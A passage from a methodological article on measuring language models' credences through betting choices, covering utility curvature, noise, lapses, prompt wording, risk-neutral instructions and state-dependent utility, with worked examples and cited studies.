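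Ramsey's method takes a manageable but not small number of calls. If each point of indifference takes 40 runs at each of five amounts, the six coin bets that located u(36) take 1,200 calls and the five trade-off steps take 1,000. Pricing the ticket on E adds 200. Once the scale exists, every further event takes another 200 calls, about as many as finding its matching probability directly. The method therefore saves no effort over bets with equal prizes, but it lets a researcher interpret bets with unequal prizes, including those already collected from the same model with the same kind of prompt.

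Errors carry forward because each answer sets the amounts in the next question. If the agent with square-root utility prices the first coin bet at 27 instead of 25 and makes no other mistake, its inferred credence in E drops from 0.60 to 0.58. In the trade-off method, Wakker and Deneffe expect the ninth value to have three times the error of the first if the errors are independent. They recommend checking the sequence with larger steps. In the example above, 16 on heads and 100 on tails should be as good as 0 on heads and 196 on tails, and 36 and 100 should then be as good as 4 and 196.

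The method assumes that the model's utilities and credences stay constant across more than a thousand prompts. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the main failures in their models' choices came from features of the prompt that should have been economically irrelevant. The layout and wording should therefore stay the same from the first coin bet to the last event ticket. Repeating some of the first coin bets at the end would show whether the utilities had changed.

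Seeing the bet may also change the model's credence in E. Ramsey raised this objection to an earlier betting method, and Elliott points out that it also applies to Ramsey's own. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models' stated probabilities typically differed by 0.09 to 0.11 when researchers repeated the same question, and by 0.11 to 0.22 when the prompt also described how bad errors would be. The larger shifts occurred mainly in the Llama and DeepSeek models, and ordinary variation between runs accounts for part of them. Shifts in stated probabilities may not carry over to choices, but a shift of 0.2 would matter far more than the small errors in measuring u(36).

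## Estimating risk attitude and belief together

A researcher can collect all the choices first and then find the utility curve and credences that together best fit them, whereas Ramsey's method builds up the utility scale one answer at a time. The choices need to include lotteries with stated probabilities, which inform the utility curve, and bets on events, which inform the credences once the curve is known.

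The economists Andersen, Fountain, Harrison and Rutström used this design in 2014 to estimate people's beliefs and risk attitudes together. Offerman and colleagues had addressed a related problem in 2009. According to Tsakas's *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), they elicited beliefs with a scoring rule and then tested whether risk aversion or probability weighting had distorted the reports. Researchers can use reports about stated chances to correct for such distortions. Under the Brier score described earlier, an agent with square-root utility reports about 0.83 for a stated chance of 0.9. If it also reports 0.83 for an event, its credence is probably closer to 0.9.

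### One likelihood for both blocks

Let the utility of *x* points be (*x*/100)^*a*, so that 0 points have a utility of 0 and 100 points have a utility of 1. A model that switches at 36 points for the 100-point ticket on E then has a credence of

*p* = 0.36^*a*.

As before, the price alone fits a curve of pairs of *a* and credence, such as an *a* of 0.8 with a credence of 0.44. But if the model also values a fair coin flip for 100 points or nothing at 25 points, then 0.5 = 0.25^*a*, so *a* is 0.5 and the credence is 0.6.

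Real choices are noisy, so the fit uses the softmax rule. If a ticket pays 100 points with stated chance *s*, the log-odds of choosing it over a sure *x* points are α[*s* − (*x*/100)^*a*]. The formula for the event ticket is the same, but with *p*, which the researcher has to estimate, in place of the known *s*. The *likelihood* of a set of values for *a*, α and *p* is the probability of all the recorded choices under those values, found by multiplying the probabilities of the individual choices across both blocks.

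The next table shows why the fit needs the lotteries. It compares the two agents that each pay 36 points for the event ticket, with α at 20.

| Choice | Straight-line utility, credence 0.36 | Square-root utility, credence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the event ticket over a sure 30 | 77% | 74% |
| Takes the coin ticket over a sure 36 | 94% | 12% |

A single choice of the sure 36 over the coin ticket is about 15 times as probable for the second agent as for the first. The event choice hardly separates the two agents, and the small difference between them almost disappears if the first agent has an α of 17 instead of 20. With enough event choices, one could in principle detect the remaining difference, but only if the softmax rule described the model's noise almost perfectly, which is not a safe assumption.

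A researcher could also estimate *a* from the lotteries, treat it as exact and then solve for the credence. In this example the credence estimate would be the same, but its reported margin of error would be too small because it would leave out the uncertainty about *a*. Fitting the blocks together includes that uncertainty.

### How an error in utility reaches the credence

If the lotteries show only that *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a price of 36 points implies a credence between 0.54 and 0.66. The table gives the same calculation for other prices.

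| Price of the 100-point ticket | Credence if *a* = 0.5 | Range if *a* is between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.28 |
| 36 | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| 81 | 0.90 | 0.88 to 0.92 |

For small errors, the credence changes by about *p* ln *p* times the proportional error in *a*. This change is largest in absolute terms at a credence of about 0.37, but relative to the credence it keeps growing as the event becomes less likely. In the first row, the upper end of the range is more than three times the lower end.

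Suppose the standard error is 0.05 for *a* and one point for the price of 36. The error in *a* contributes about 0.031 to the standard error of the credence, and the error in the price contributes about 0.008. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard error is about 0.032. Running more lotteries would reduce it, but running the event ticket another thousand times would hardly help.

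An error in *a* also shifts every inferred credence in the same direction. If the researcher underestimates *a*, all the credences come out too high. The ranking of events by likelihood stays the same, but the sums of credences change. For example, prices of 36 and 16 for tickets on E and not-E imply credences that sum to 1.14 if *a* is 0.4 and 0.87 if *a* is 0.6. Separate error bars for each event would not show that the errors are linked.

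### What varied lotteries can identify

Helzner analyses both blocks in detail. In his general setup, an option can lead to any of several outcomes. By convention, the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1. The model's beliefs assign a probability to each outcome of each option.

These beliefs affect event choices only through each option's expected utility. Suppose the outcomes are 0, 36 and 100 points, with utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1. An option with an expected utility of 0.6 might give 36 points for certain, or a 60% chance of 100 points and a 40% chance of nothing. If the utility of 36 points is also unknown, even more combinations of beliefs and utilities give the same expected utility. Helzner claims that realistic amounts of data barely separate beliefs from utilities in his basic model, not that separating them is impossible.

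Lotteries remove the beliefs from the problem, and Helzner proves that sufficiently varied ones identify the utility of every outcome along with α. A small case shows how. A researcher offers two choices:

1. A 60% chance of 100 points or a 50% chance of 100 points. The expected utilities differ by 0.1 whatever the utility of 36 points is, so the log-odds are 0.1 × α.
2. A sure 36 points or a 50% chance of 100 points. If *v* is the utility of 36 points, the log-odds are α × (*v* − 0.5).

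If the model takes the first option 88% of the time in both cases, both log-odds are 2. The first choice gives an α of 20, and the second then gives a *v* of 0.6. This calculation requires no formula for the utility curve. If the model is indifferent between 36 points and the event ticket, its credence in E is 0.6 under the shared assumptions.

The proof requires the lotteries' probabilities to vary in enough independent ways. For example, choices among 20%, 50% and 80% chances of winning 100 points can identify α but not the value of 36 points, because 36 points is not a possible outcome of any of them. With K outcomes, the set must include at least K lotteries whose probabilities are linearly independent, meaning that no lottery's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others', even with negative weights. The choices must also link every lottery to every other, directly or through other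 lotteries, so that all their values are on one scale. Helzner checked that the 15 lotteries in his simulation, which had three outcomes, met the first condition.

### Why the simulated lotteries helped so little

Helzner then simulated 100 agents, each with its own beliefs, utilities and choice sensitivity, and compared the estimates from different sets of each agent's choices. Replacing 25 of 50 event choices with lottery choices narrowed the 90% intervals for utility by only 0.8% and did not detectably change the average error in the utility estimates. It also didn't improve the estimates of α, whose error was 8.1% larger (90% interval from 22.0% larger to 6.8% smaller). Increasing the number of event choices from 25 to 50 reduced the error in α by 27.1%.

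The lotteries added almost nothing, even though they guarantee identification. This may be only weak evidence against the two-block design, because the simulated agents were very noisy. Helzner drew α from a distribution with a median of 1 and about 90% of its values between 0.19 and 5.18. An agent with an α of 1 chooses 100 points over nothing only 73% of the time.

The effect on precision is easy to calculate. If α is known and every choice is close to even, the standard error of the sure amount's utility after *n* lotteries is about 2/(α√*n*). For 25 lotteries this gives:

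| α | Standard error of the utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.02 |

A researcher who knows only that the utility is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, starts with a standard deviation of 0.29. When α is 1, twenty-five lotteries can't reduce this uncertainty much, even if all of them are well chosen, and Helzner did not optimise his. When α is 20, they would allow the researcher to estimate the utility fairly precisely.

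Helzner's estimates of α for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the urn task ranged from 52 to 110. The fits used many free belief parameters and a starting assumption that favoured high values, so the estimates may not hold for bets on points. They still suggest that 0.8% is a poor forecast for a model that chooses consistently. The gain from a lottery block depends on α and has to be calculated for the value in question.

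### Beliefs that no amount of data could recover

A more basic limitation of the language-model part of Helzner's study is that it fitted only event choices, without a lottery block, and did not identify the belief parameters at all.

The reason is how the fit represents beliefs. A separate model turned GPT-4o's or Claude's written assessment of each claim or gamble into a list of numbers, which the researcher reduced to 32 features. A table of weights then converted these features into probabilities for the possible outcomes. The table has 64 free weights for three outcomes and 96 for the four outcomes of the urn task. But each task had only 30 claims or gambles, which give at most 29 independent differences in expected utility. Repeating the choices would measure these differences more precisely but would not add any new ones.

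The smaller simulated design did not have this problem. It had 10 free weights and up to 14 differences, and Helzner checked numerically that the weights were identifiable near each of 20 sets of values. The estimates from the simulated data were still poor, because the agents made too few choices given how noisy they were.

Using one credence per event removes much of the difficulty. A ticket that pays 100 points or nothing has two outcomes, so a single number describes the belief, and a single expected utility can determine that number once the utility scale is known. Ten events need ten credences, however long their descriptions are. But these ten estimates don't provide a credence for an eleventh event. A fit based on features could provide one, though it might be inaccurate.

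A simpler belief model, with one credence per event, lets the event bets contribute more, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. Simple tickets without lotteries still give the same curve, *p* = 0.36^*a*. For very noisy agents, the benefit from 25 lotteries would also remain small, because beliefs do not enter the lottery block.

### Testing what the two blocks share

The joint fit uses information from lotteries to interpret event bets. This works only if some parameters are the same in both, and the assumptions about which ones are the same matter more than the choice of fitting method.

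**Choice sensitivity.** Helzner assumes that α is equal in the two blocks and says he has not tested this. The assumption could easily be false for a language model that reasons before choosing, because its credence in an event may vary from run to run while a stated 50% does not. For example, if the true α is 20 for lotteries and 10 for event bets, a model with square-root utility and a credence of 0.6 takes a sure 49 points over the event ticket 73% of the time. Fitting both blocks with an α of 20 would give a credence of 0.65. If the only sure amount were 25 points, the same fit would give 0.55. Offering both amounts makes the errors roughly cancel. Fitting a separate α for each block also takes little extra work, and researchers can check whether it improves predictions of choices left out of the fit.

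**Utility.** Event bets with two prizes above zero can test whether the utility curve from the lotteries also applies to bets on events. An agent with square-root utility and a credence of 0.6 in E pays 36 points for the simple ticket and 64 for a bet that pays 100 points if E occurs and 25 otherwise. Within the power family, only an *a* of 0.5 fits both prices, so the event block gives its own estimate of *a* to compare with the one from the lotteries.

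The comparison needs accurate prices. A model that paid 36 points for the simple ticket would pay 68 for the second bet if *a* were 0.4 and 61 if *a* were 0.6. For the plain coin bet, it would pay about 18 and 32 points respectively, a difference about twice as large. Event bets with several outcomes therefore contain some information about utility, but not much, which is a milder version of Helzner's result.

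If the model weights credences and stated chances by the same function, and both tickets pay 100 points or nothing, the probability weighting can cancel, as it does for matching probabilities. It won't cancel if the model prefers known odds to unknown ones. If an agent has a credence of 0.6 but treats event tickets as if the chance were 0.52, its credence will be estimated as 0.52, and more data will narrow the interval around that number without correcting the error.

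Events with obvious probabilities can link the blocks. The researcher could offer 100 points if a card from a shuffled deck is a heart, without stating the 25% chance, and treat the offer as an event bet in the fit. With square-root utility and no probability weighting, the model should value the bet at about 6 points. If it values the bet at 4, the fit returns a credence of 0.20, and some step in the method has gone wrong. Recovering 0.25 is reassuring only to a limited extent, because a card draw is more like a lottery than a question about kidney disease is.

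**The value of points when E occurs.** The two-block design separates belief from the curvature of utility, but it assumes that a point is worth the same whether or not E occurs. As with Ramsey's coin, ordinary bets can't confirm this assumption. Tsakas gives the general result that any credence between 0 and 1 can account for the same choices if the utility of the prizes may depend on the event. For example, the agent with square-root utility and a credence of 0.6 makes the same choices as an agent with a credence of 0.3 to whom points are worth twice as much when E occurs and 4/7 as much when it doesn't. The event ticket has the same value to both agents because 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. So does a sure amount, or a lottery unconnected with E, because 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4/7 = 1.

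### Mechanisms left out of the fit

A fit can also go wrong because the language model does something the fit has no parameter for. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, make this argument about social dilemmas. They had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play games that involved contributing to a shared fund, preventing a collective loss or managing a shared resource. A model that contributes little may care little about its partner, or it may plan only one round ahead or discount later benefits. A fit that assumes perfect planning has to attribute the low contribution to the model's preferences.

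Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the preferences together with five behavioural parameters: choice sensitivity, discounting, short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat the last action, and a rate of purely random choices, or *lapses*. When they removed these parameters and assumed that the models planned perfectly and chose almost without noise, their predictions of unseen choices became worse. This supports including the parameters, but it does not directly measure how biased the preference estimates are without them.

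Most of these mechanisms don't apply to a single bet in a fresh conversation, but lapses do, and they can substantially distort the estimated credence. Suppose a model has square-root utility and an α of 20, but picks at random 10% of the time. A researcher offers it the coin ticket against sure amounts of 36 and 64 points. It takes the 36 points 84% of the time and the 64 points 95% of the time. A softmax fit without lapses matches both rates exactly, with an *a* of 0.34 and an α of about 8. If the model's choices on the event ticket divide evenly at 36 points, a researcher using this *a* will infer a credence of 0.71 when the true credence is 0.6.

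The quality of the fit would not reveal the mistake, because both sure amounts lie above the switching point of 25, so lapses always make the larger utility advantage look smaller than it is. Adding a sure 16 points, which the model takes 16% of the time, makes the mistake detectable. The rates at 16 and 36 points are then symmetrical around 50%, which requires an *a* of 0.5, and lapses explain why the rate at 64 points falls short of nearly 100%.

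Adding mechanisms to a model makes their effects harder to separate. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating everything jointly "does not establish a unique separation" between preferences and decision-making. Either a low weight on the partner or a short planning horizon can still fit the same choices. The joint fit then gives wide, linked uncertainties, which is an improvement on a single confident answer, but only new kinds of choices can distinguish the two explanations.

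Their results also suggest that parameters may not carry over between blocks. All three models put about equal weight on their own and their partner's money in one-shot allocation tasks, but nearly zero weight on their partner's money in the games. A model's utility curve may differ as much between a lottery block written as a bare list of gambles and an event block set in a hospital. If so, a single curve fitted to both blocks would be an average that the model uses in neither.

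### Choosing lotteries and varying prompts

Lotteries are most informative when the model is close to indifferent between the options. For a model with square-root utility and an α of 20, offering a sure 90 points against the coin ticket is almost useless for estimating utility, because the model takes the sure amount 99.99% of the time. A few such questions can catch lapses, but the rest should be closer decisions. Helzner suggests comparing a middling outcome with an even chance of the best and worst. If a short pilot shows that the model takes a sure 36 points, the next lotteries can use higher stated chances or smaller sure amounts.

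With only one event to price, the researcher can vary a lottery's stated chance of winning 100 points until the model gives the lottery the same price as the event ticket, without fitting a curve. Many events at different prices would each need a separate set of lotteries, so fitting a curve becomes worthwhile.

The same approximation as before gives a rough estimate of how many questions are needed. With an α of 20, a set of 100 lottery choices and a set of 100 event choices, all near their switching points, each contribute a standard error of 0.01, so the 95% margin for the credence is about 0.03. With an α of 5, the margin is about 0.11. These margins are best cases, because α also has to be estimated and nobody can place every question at its switching point in advance.

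Running one prompt hundreds of times measures the choice rate for that prompt, but it doesn't make an unidentified quantity identifiable or remove the effect of the wording. Suppose harmless changes in wording move the price of the coin bet by about 4 points in either direction. A single wording might then give a price of 21 or 29 instead of 25, and the credence inferred from the 36-point event ticket would be 0.64 or 0.56. Running that wording a thousand times would not reduce this error. Averaging over 20 wordings with 50 runs each would reduce the error from wording to about 0.9 points, if the effects of the wordings are independent.

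Some repetition is still useful, because it shows how noisy the model is on a fixed question. For each game, Abels and colleagues ran 100 scenarios ten times each to help estimate choice sensitivity and lapses, and another 400 once each to cover more situations. To calculate the uncertainty in their predictions, they resampled whole scenarios rather than individual rounds, which avoids counting repeated answers as independent evidence. They used only one wording for each game, so their 500 scenarios vary the incentives but don't test the effect of wording.

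### Checking recovery on simulated agents

Before paying for any model calls, a researcher can use simulation to check whether the planned lotteries and bets are enough to estimate *a*, α and each credence. The researcher chooses true values for these parameters, simulates choices on the same lotteries and bets, fits the model, and compares the estimates with the true values. Repeating this many times with different true values shows the typical error and whether the 90% intervals contain the true values about 90% of the time. In one set of 50 simulations by Helzner, the interval for α contained the true value 45 times.

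Intervals can have good coverage even when the data add little information. Helzner ran a stricter calibration test with 999 simulated data sets and found no fault in the intervals for α, the beliefs or the utilities, even though the data had barely improved the estimates of the beliefs and utilities. This is possible because a 90% interval based only on the starting assumptions will contain the truth 90% of the time if the true values come from those assumptions. The researcher should therefore also report how much the data narrowed each interval. In Helzner's language-model fits, the standard deviation of log α fell from 0.75 before the data to between 0.21 and 0.29 afterwards, so those estimates of α did reflect the choices.

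Simulating the two agents that both value the event ticket at 36 points is a useful test of whether the planned design can recover credences. If it can't return clearly different credences for them, it won't do so for a language model either. The researcher should then simulate agents that break the fit's assumptions, for example by having lapses, a lower α on event bets or a dislike of unknown odds. The fit may recover the credence well despite lapses or a lower α if the sure amounts are balanced around the switching points. If the agent dislikes unknown odds, the estimated credence will usually be off by the full size of that dislike, and the researcher can use the simulation to find how large the dislike would have to be to change the conclusion.

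## Instructing the model to maximise expected value

Measuring a model's utility takes hundreds of calls, and the result may not carry over from lotteries to events. Researchers can use fewer calls by prescribing the utility in the prompt. They tell the model that only the expected number of points counts, then offer it a choice between the 100-point ticket on E and a range of sure amounts. If the model switches from the ticket to the sure amount at 36 points, they infer a credence of 0.36 in E.

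If the model fully complied with the instruction, neither curvature in its utility function nor a dislike of unknown odds would affect its choices. It would give equal gains and losses equal weight, and value a point the same whether or not E occurred. Ordinary bets can't test whether a point has the same value in both cases, which makes prescribing this attractive. But the researcher then has to show that the model complied and that the probability it used was its own.

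### Wording the instruction

The table gives an example of each common approach.

| Approach | Example wording |
|---|---|
| Stated goal | "Choose the option that gives you more points on average. Nothing else matters." |
| Risk-neutral persona | "You are a player who would pay exactly 50 points for an even chance of 100." |
| Formula | "Multiply the prize by the chance of winning it. Take the ticket if the result is above the sure amount." |
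| Written calculation | "Before choosing, write down your probability for E and the expected points from each option." |

A stated goal doesn't give the model a persona, but it leaves the model to work out what the goal implies. A persona describes a kind of player, and the model may infer other traits of that player, including the player's beliefs. The formula and the written calculation leave less room for the model's own utility to affect the bet. However, a written calculation requires the model to state its probability, so the researcher could use that probability and ignore the bet.

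Asking a model to choose rationally does not tell it to maximise expected value, because an agent with square-root utility can also be rational. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked models to act as "a rational investor who makes decisions using the 'expected utility' framework". One problem offers a choice between a sure $500 and a 50% chance of $1,000, then a choice between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. They count a response as rational if it takes the sure option both times, whereas an agent that maximises expected dollars would be indifferent both times. A longer version of their prompt told models to use a concave utility function. A model that obeyed it would be risk-averse, so a researcher would still have to correct for the curvature of its utility function when inferring its credences from bets on events.

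### How far instructions move choices

Bini and colleagues tested twelve models released between 2022 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on sixteen classic questions about preferences and beliefs. The rational-investor sentence raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on the preference questions and 3.3 points on the belief questions. These gains are small given that the large models often gave the typical human answer to a preference question more than half the time.

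More guidance did not help. On three questions about prospect theory, a four-step procedure for computing expected utility had no significant effect beyond that of the investor sentence. A summary of prospect theory, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points. Bini and colleagues suggest that information overload caused the drop. The summary may also have made the models more likely to give typical human answers. Either way, a prompt for event bets shouldn't include a list of biases to avoid.

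The investor sentence also made models more likely to describe their reasoning as analytical. Once Bini and colleagues controlled for this and for the models' stated confidence, the sentence's effect on answers to the preference questions almost disappeared. This somewhat supports asking for a calculation directly, although the models labelled their own reasoning, possibly inaccurately.

The best experiment on risk personas used second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, because your bid determines whether you win but not what you pay. This holds for both cautious and bold bidders, as long as they prefer more money to less. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran these auctions with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, and defined each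 persona by what it would pay for a coin toss worth $0 or $10.

| Persona | Would pay for the coin toss | Average bid minus value |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −$2.67 |
| Risk-neutral | $5 | −$1.82 |
| Risk-averse | $4 | −$4.71 |

The risk-neutral persona removed about a third of the average underbidding. The average is of signed errors, so a few high bids could also account for part of the improvement. The same persona made rankings less accurate in a second task, where models ranked schools and an honest ranking was always best.

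Since the best bid does not depend on risk attitude, a bidder that understood the auction would have ignored the persona. The models instead seem to have acted out what a cautious or neutral bidder might do. A persona could likewise shift a model's price for an event ticket by an amount that has little to do with the utility curve the persona describes. Laying out the possible payoffs worked better, roughly halving the models' departures from the best strategy in both tasks. Zhu and colleagues chose models that still made errors, and report that more capable ones were already close to the best strategy.

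### Changing a direction or matching a curve

Making a model bolder or more cautious is easier than giving it a particular utility function. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small open-weight models a standard questionnaire on financial risk tolerance. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 22.7 with a plain prompt, 44.6 with an aggressive one and 15.9 with a cautious one. The researchers then showed models up to 40 choices made by an agent with a known utility function and asked them to follow the pattern. More examples did not improve the models' choices on new lotteries.

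This shows that a large change in a questionnaire score is poor evidence of a precise change in utility. It does not prove that a risk-neutral instruction would fail, because a model can find the risk-neutral choice by multiplying, whereas it would have to infer a logarithmic curve from examples.

*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) found a similar gap using 400 personas that described people's jobs, ages and interests. Two models were asked to classify each person's risk attitude and, acting as that person, to invest $10 and to choose between gambles and sure amounts.

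| Model and persona | Classified as risk-averse | Invested in shares | Fitted exponent for gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, men | 24.5% | $6.33 | 1.218 |
| Llama 3 8B, women | 94.5% | $5.11 | 1.219 |
| OLMo 2 7B, men | 16% | $7.13 | 1.005 |
| OLMo 2 7B, women | 90% | $6.50 | 1.005 |

The models applied a strong stereotype when asked about risk attitudes and a weaker one when investing, but the exponents barely differed between personas. The fitting method may partly explain this. The published formula sets the sure amount equal to the gamble's utility without converting it back into dollars. With no probability weighting, the formula would give an exponent of 0.98 to an agent that valued a 30% chance of $200 (otherwise $100) at only $120, although that agent is clearly risk-averse. The formula could therefore hide real differences.

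### Training and steering

Training can make a model match a utility curve more closely. Wang, Li and Chen used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, on choices generated by six target utility functions. The trained models agreed with the target on 85% to 98% of new lotteries. The target functions predicted 94% to nearly 100%, because the generated choices included some noise. None of the six targets was a straight line, so the experiment doesn't show how well training can produce risk neutrality.

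A researcher can also intervene in a model's activations. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma 2 9B choose between gambles 3,000 times and used regression to find a direction in its activations that tracked its preferences. Adding this direction made the model take more risks, and subtracting it made the model take fewer. A direction computed from words about risk and safety had little effect.

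Both methods can alter more than utility. The model that Wang, Li and Chen trained to be the most risk-seeking also gave various activities the lowest risk ratings. Steering Gemma along the direction found from its choices changed its ratings of real-world risks. Such ratings mix probability with a feeling about danger, so they don't prove that the models' credences changed. But if a researcher trains a model to be risk-neutral and then infers its credences from the prices of its event tickets, those credences may differ from the original model's.

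### Measuring the curvature that remains

Researchers who rely on a risk-neutral instruction need to check that it worked. They run lotteries with stated probabilities under the same instruction and estimate the utility curve from the model's prices. A fully compliant model prices an even chance of 100 points at 50 points, and a 10% chance of 100 points at 10.

Suppose a model pays 25 points for an even chance of winning 100 points without the instruction, and 42 points with it. The instruction closes about two-thirds of the gap to the expected value of 50 points and raises the exponent of the model's power utility function from 0.5 to 0.8. Suppose the model also has a credence of 0.1 in some event. It would pay 1 point without the instruction, and about 5.6 points with it, for a ticket worth 100 points if the event occurs. A researcher who assumes full compliance would infer a credence of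 0.056 from the second price, little more than half the true value. Raising 0.056 to the power 0.8 recovers the credence of 0.1, provided that the same utility function applies to the bet on the event.

For unlikely events, the check has to be precise. If the researcher accepts any price between 48 and 52 for the even chance, the exponent could be from 0.94 to 1.06. An event ticket priced at 5 points would then imply a credence between 0.042 and 0.059.

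*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) contains items that state the goal "Maximise expected value" and could serve as a finer test. The risk-neutral items include two separate gambles, a 50% chance of $201 and a 50% chance of $199. If the alternative is a sure $100, an agent that takes the $201 gamble and refuses the $199 one has an exponent between 0.993 and 1.007. A model that judged these options intuitively would choose almost at random, so consistently correct choices would indicate that it was calculating.

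Exact ties are less useful. When Payne required GPT-4o and o3 to choose in his mathematical version, they took the risk-free option every time, and one solution calls it "a natural tie-breaker". Payne describes this as an aversion to variance, but it could be a rule that applies only to ties. A model with such a rule would still take a gamble worth half a dollar more than the sure amount, so its switching point would be almost exactly right.

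The lotteries should also be ones on which the model is risk-averse without the instruction. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B's utility for gains was close to linear when the model reasoned without an emotional prompt, and *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* reports that models in many cases seem to treat the amount of a good as its utility. If such a model prices plain lotteries correctly under the instruction, we can't tell whether the instruction had any effect. The pension-fund story, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse, would be a better test. Running it with and without the instruction would show how much risk aversion the instruction removes.

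### Why good lottery prices don't settle event bets

A lottery gives the model the probability it has to multiply by the payoff. When the bet is on an event, the model has to estimate that probability itself, and a preference can affect the estimate without affecting the model's lottery choices.

For example, a model might think that E has a probability of about 0.6, but that anything from 0.5 to 0.7 is reasonable. To be safe, it uses 0.5, multiplies by 100 and pays 50 points. It follows the formula and would price every stated-probability lottery correctly, yet the inferred credence is too low by 0.1. If it treats not-E the same way, it uses 0.3 instead of 0.4 and pays 30 points. If its credences are coherent, the two prices should add up to 100, so their total of 80 reveals the error.

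A model might also skip the calculation when a prompt describes a patient instead of a lottery, and give the cautious answer that its training encourages in medical contexts. Its written reasoning may not reveal this. In the auctions, the prompts that improved bids did not produce matching improvements in the models' stated plans, and one prompt changed the plans without detectably improving the bids. A sentence such as "I will maximise expected points" is therefore weak evidence that the model is following the instruction.

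A bet on E with two prizes above zero can again test for curvature on events. If a model pays 36 points for the simple ticket and maximises expected points, it should pay 52 for a bet that pays 100 points if E occurs and 25 otherwise. If its utility function still had an exponent of 0.8, it would pay about 56. This test would catch a model that followed the instruction on lotteries but reverted to a curved utility function on events. It would miss the model that used 0.5 to be safe, because that model's prices are consistent with a credence of 0.5.

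### Whether the bet is still a bet

A further, conceptual objection is that the bet may no longer provide an independent check on the model's stated probabilities. An instructed model may pick a probability, multiply it by 100 and give the result as its price, because that is what a risk-neutral agent would do. A price of 36 points then only restates a probability of 36%. If the model states probabilities carelessly or dishonestly, its prices will be equally unreliable.

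A model given a persona may bet on the persona's probability instead of its own. Suppose a model would put a start-up's chance of success at 0.3 but imagines that a hard-headed trader would say 0.2. When playing the trader, it pays 20 points, which may be an accurate answer about the trader but understates the model's own credence. The results of Bini and colleagues give this worry some support, since the investor sentence changed answers about beliefs as well as preferences, though the effect on beliefs was only marginally significant.

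The best reply is that following a stated payoff rule still involves using a credence. A person who plays a board game for points they don't care about still relies on their beliefs about the dice. A number counts as a credence if it guides action towards whatever goal the agent has, and an instruction can supply the goal. This fits a definition of credence as whatever number best accounts for a model's choices. But if the number guides the model's choices only when it is told to maximise expected points, calling it the model's credence seems wrong.

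Choices between tickets with the same prize can test this, because they don't depend on utility and so need no instruction. The researcher compares three numbers for each event: the probability the model states, its price for the 100-point ticket under the instruction, and its matching probability without the instruction. The three numbers should come from separate conversations, and the model should choose without first writing down a probability. The table shows three possible patterns.

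| Stated probability | Instructed price | Matching probability | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60 | 0.60 | One credence guides all three, and the instructed bet adds little |
| 0.60 | 60 | 0.45 | The instructed bet repeats the verbal report |
| 0.60 | 45 | 0.45 | The instructed bet reflects a credence that the report misses |

A pattern across many events would be much stronger evidence than a result for one event. In the last two rows, a dislike of event tickets could also explain the low matching probability, so the researcher would need the matching probability for not-E too.

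The same design can test a persona. Utility cancels when the prizes are equal, so a persona that only makes the model risk-neutral should leave every matching probability unchanged. If any of them change, the persona has altered the model's beliefs or its attitude to betting on events, and the researcher should go back to a plainly stated goal.

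## Bets on outcomes the model cares about

Utility cancels from bets with equal prizes only if the prize is worth the same whichever event occurs. This is plausible for a bet on the depth of a lake, but less so for "the outbreak will kill more than 1,000 people" or "the developer will retire this model by December", because the prize may be worth more or less to the model if the event happens. An agent has *state-dependent utility* if its utility for a prize depends on the state of the world. Ramsey avoided the problem by choosing an ethically neutral proposition for his coin bets, but a researcher who wants a model's credence in an outbreak has to use a bet on the outbreak, even if the model cares about the outcome.

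### Why more choices do not help

Let an agent have a credence of *p* in an event D, a utility function u_D for points if D occurs and another, u_N, if it doesn't. An option that pays *x* points if D occurs and *y* points otherwise has an expected utility of

*p* × u_D(*x*) + (1 − *p*) × u_N(*y*).

Now take any other credence *q* strictly between 0 and 1. Multiply u_D by *p*/*q* and u_N by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). An agent with credence *q* and these new utilities gives the same option an expected utility of

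*q* × (*p*/*q*) × u_D(*x*) + (1 − *q*) × ((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) × u_N(*y*).

Both *q* and 1 − *q* cancel, which leaves the original expression. This works for every *x* and *y*, so the two agents make the same choices from every menu. Here is the calculation for credences of 0.2 and 0.5:

| Option | Credence 0.2, a point is always worth 1 | Credence 0.5, a point is worth 0.4 if D occurs and 1.6 if not |
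|---|---|---|
| 100 points if D occurs | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.5 × 40 = 20 |
| 100 points if D does not occur | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 0.5 × 160 = 80 |
| 50 points for sure | 50 | 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 50 |

Noise doesn't help distinguish the agents either, because their expected utilities are equal and so, under the softmax rule, they choose each option equally often. *Do bets reveal beliefs* (Baccelli, 2015) concludes that choices between bets support only one firm inference: an agent that cares which prize it gets if D occurs has a credence in D above zero.

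If credence is defined as the number that best accounts for a model's choices, these choices don't determine it, because every number between 0 and 1 accounts for them equally well. A researcher has to add an assumption about utility or collect a different kind of choice.

### Savage's assumption and Aumann's objection

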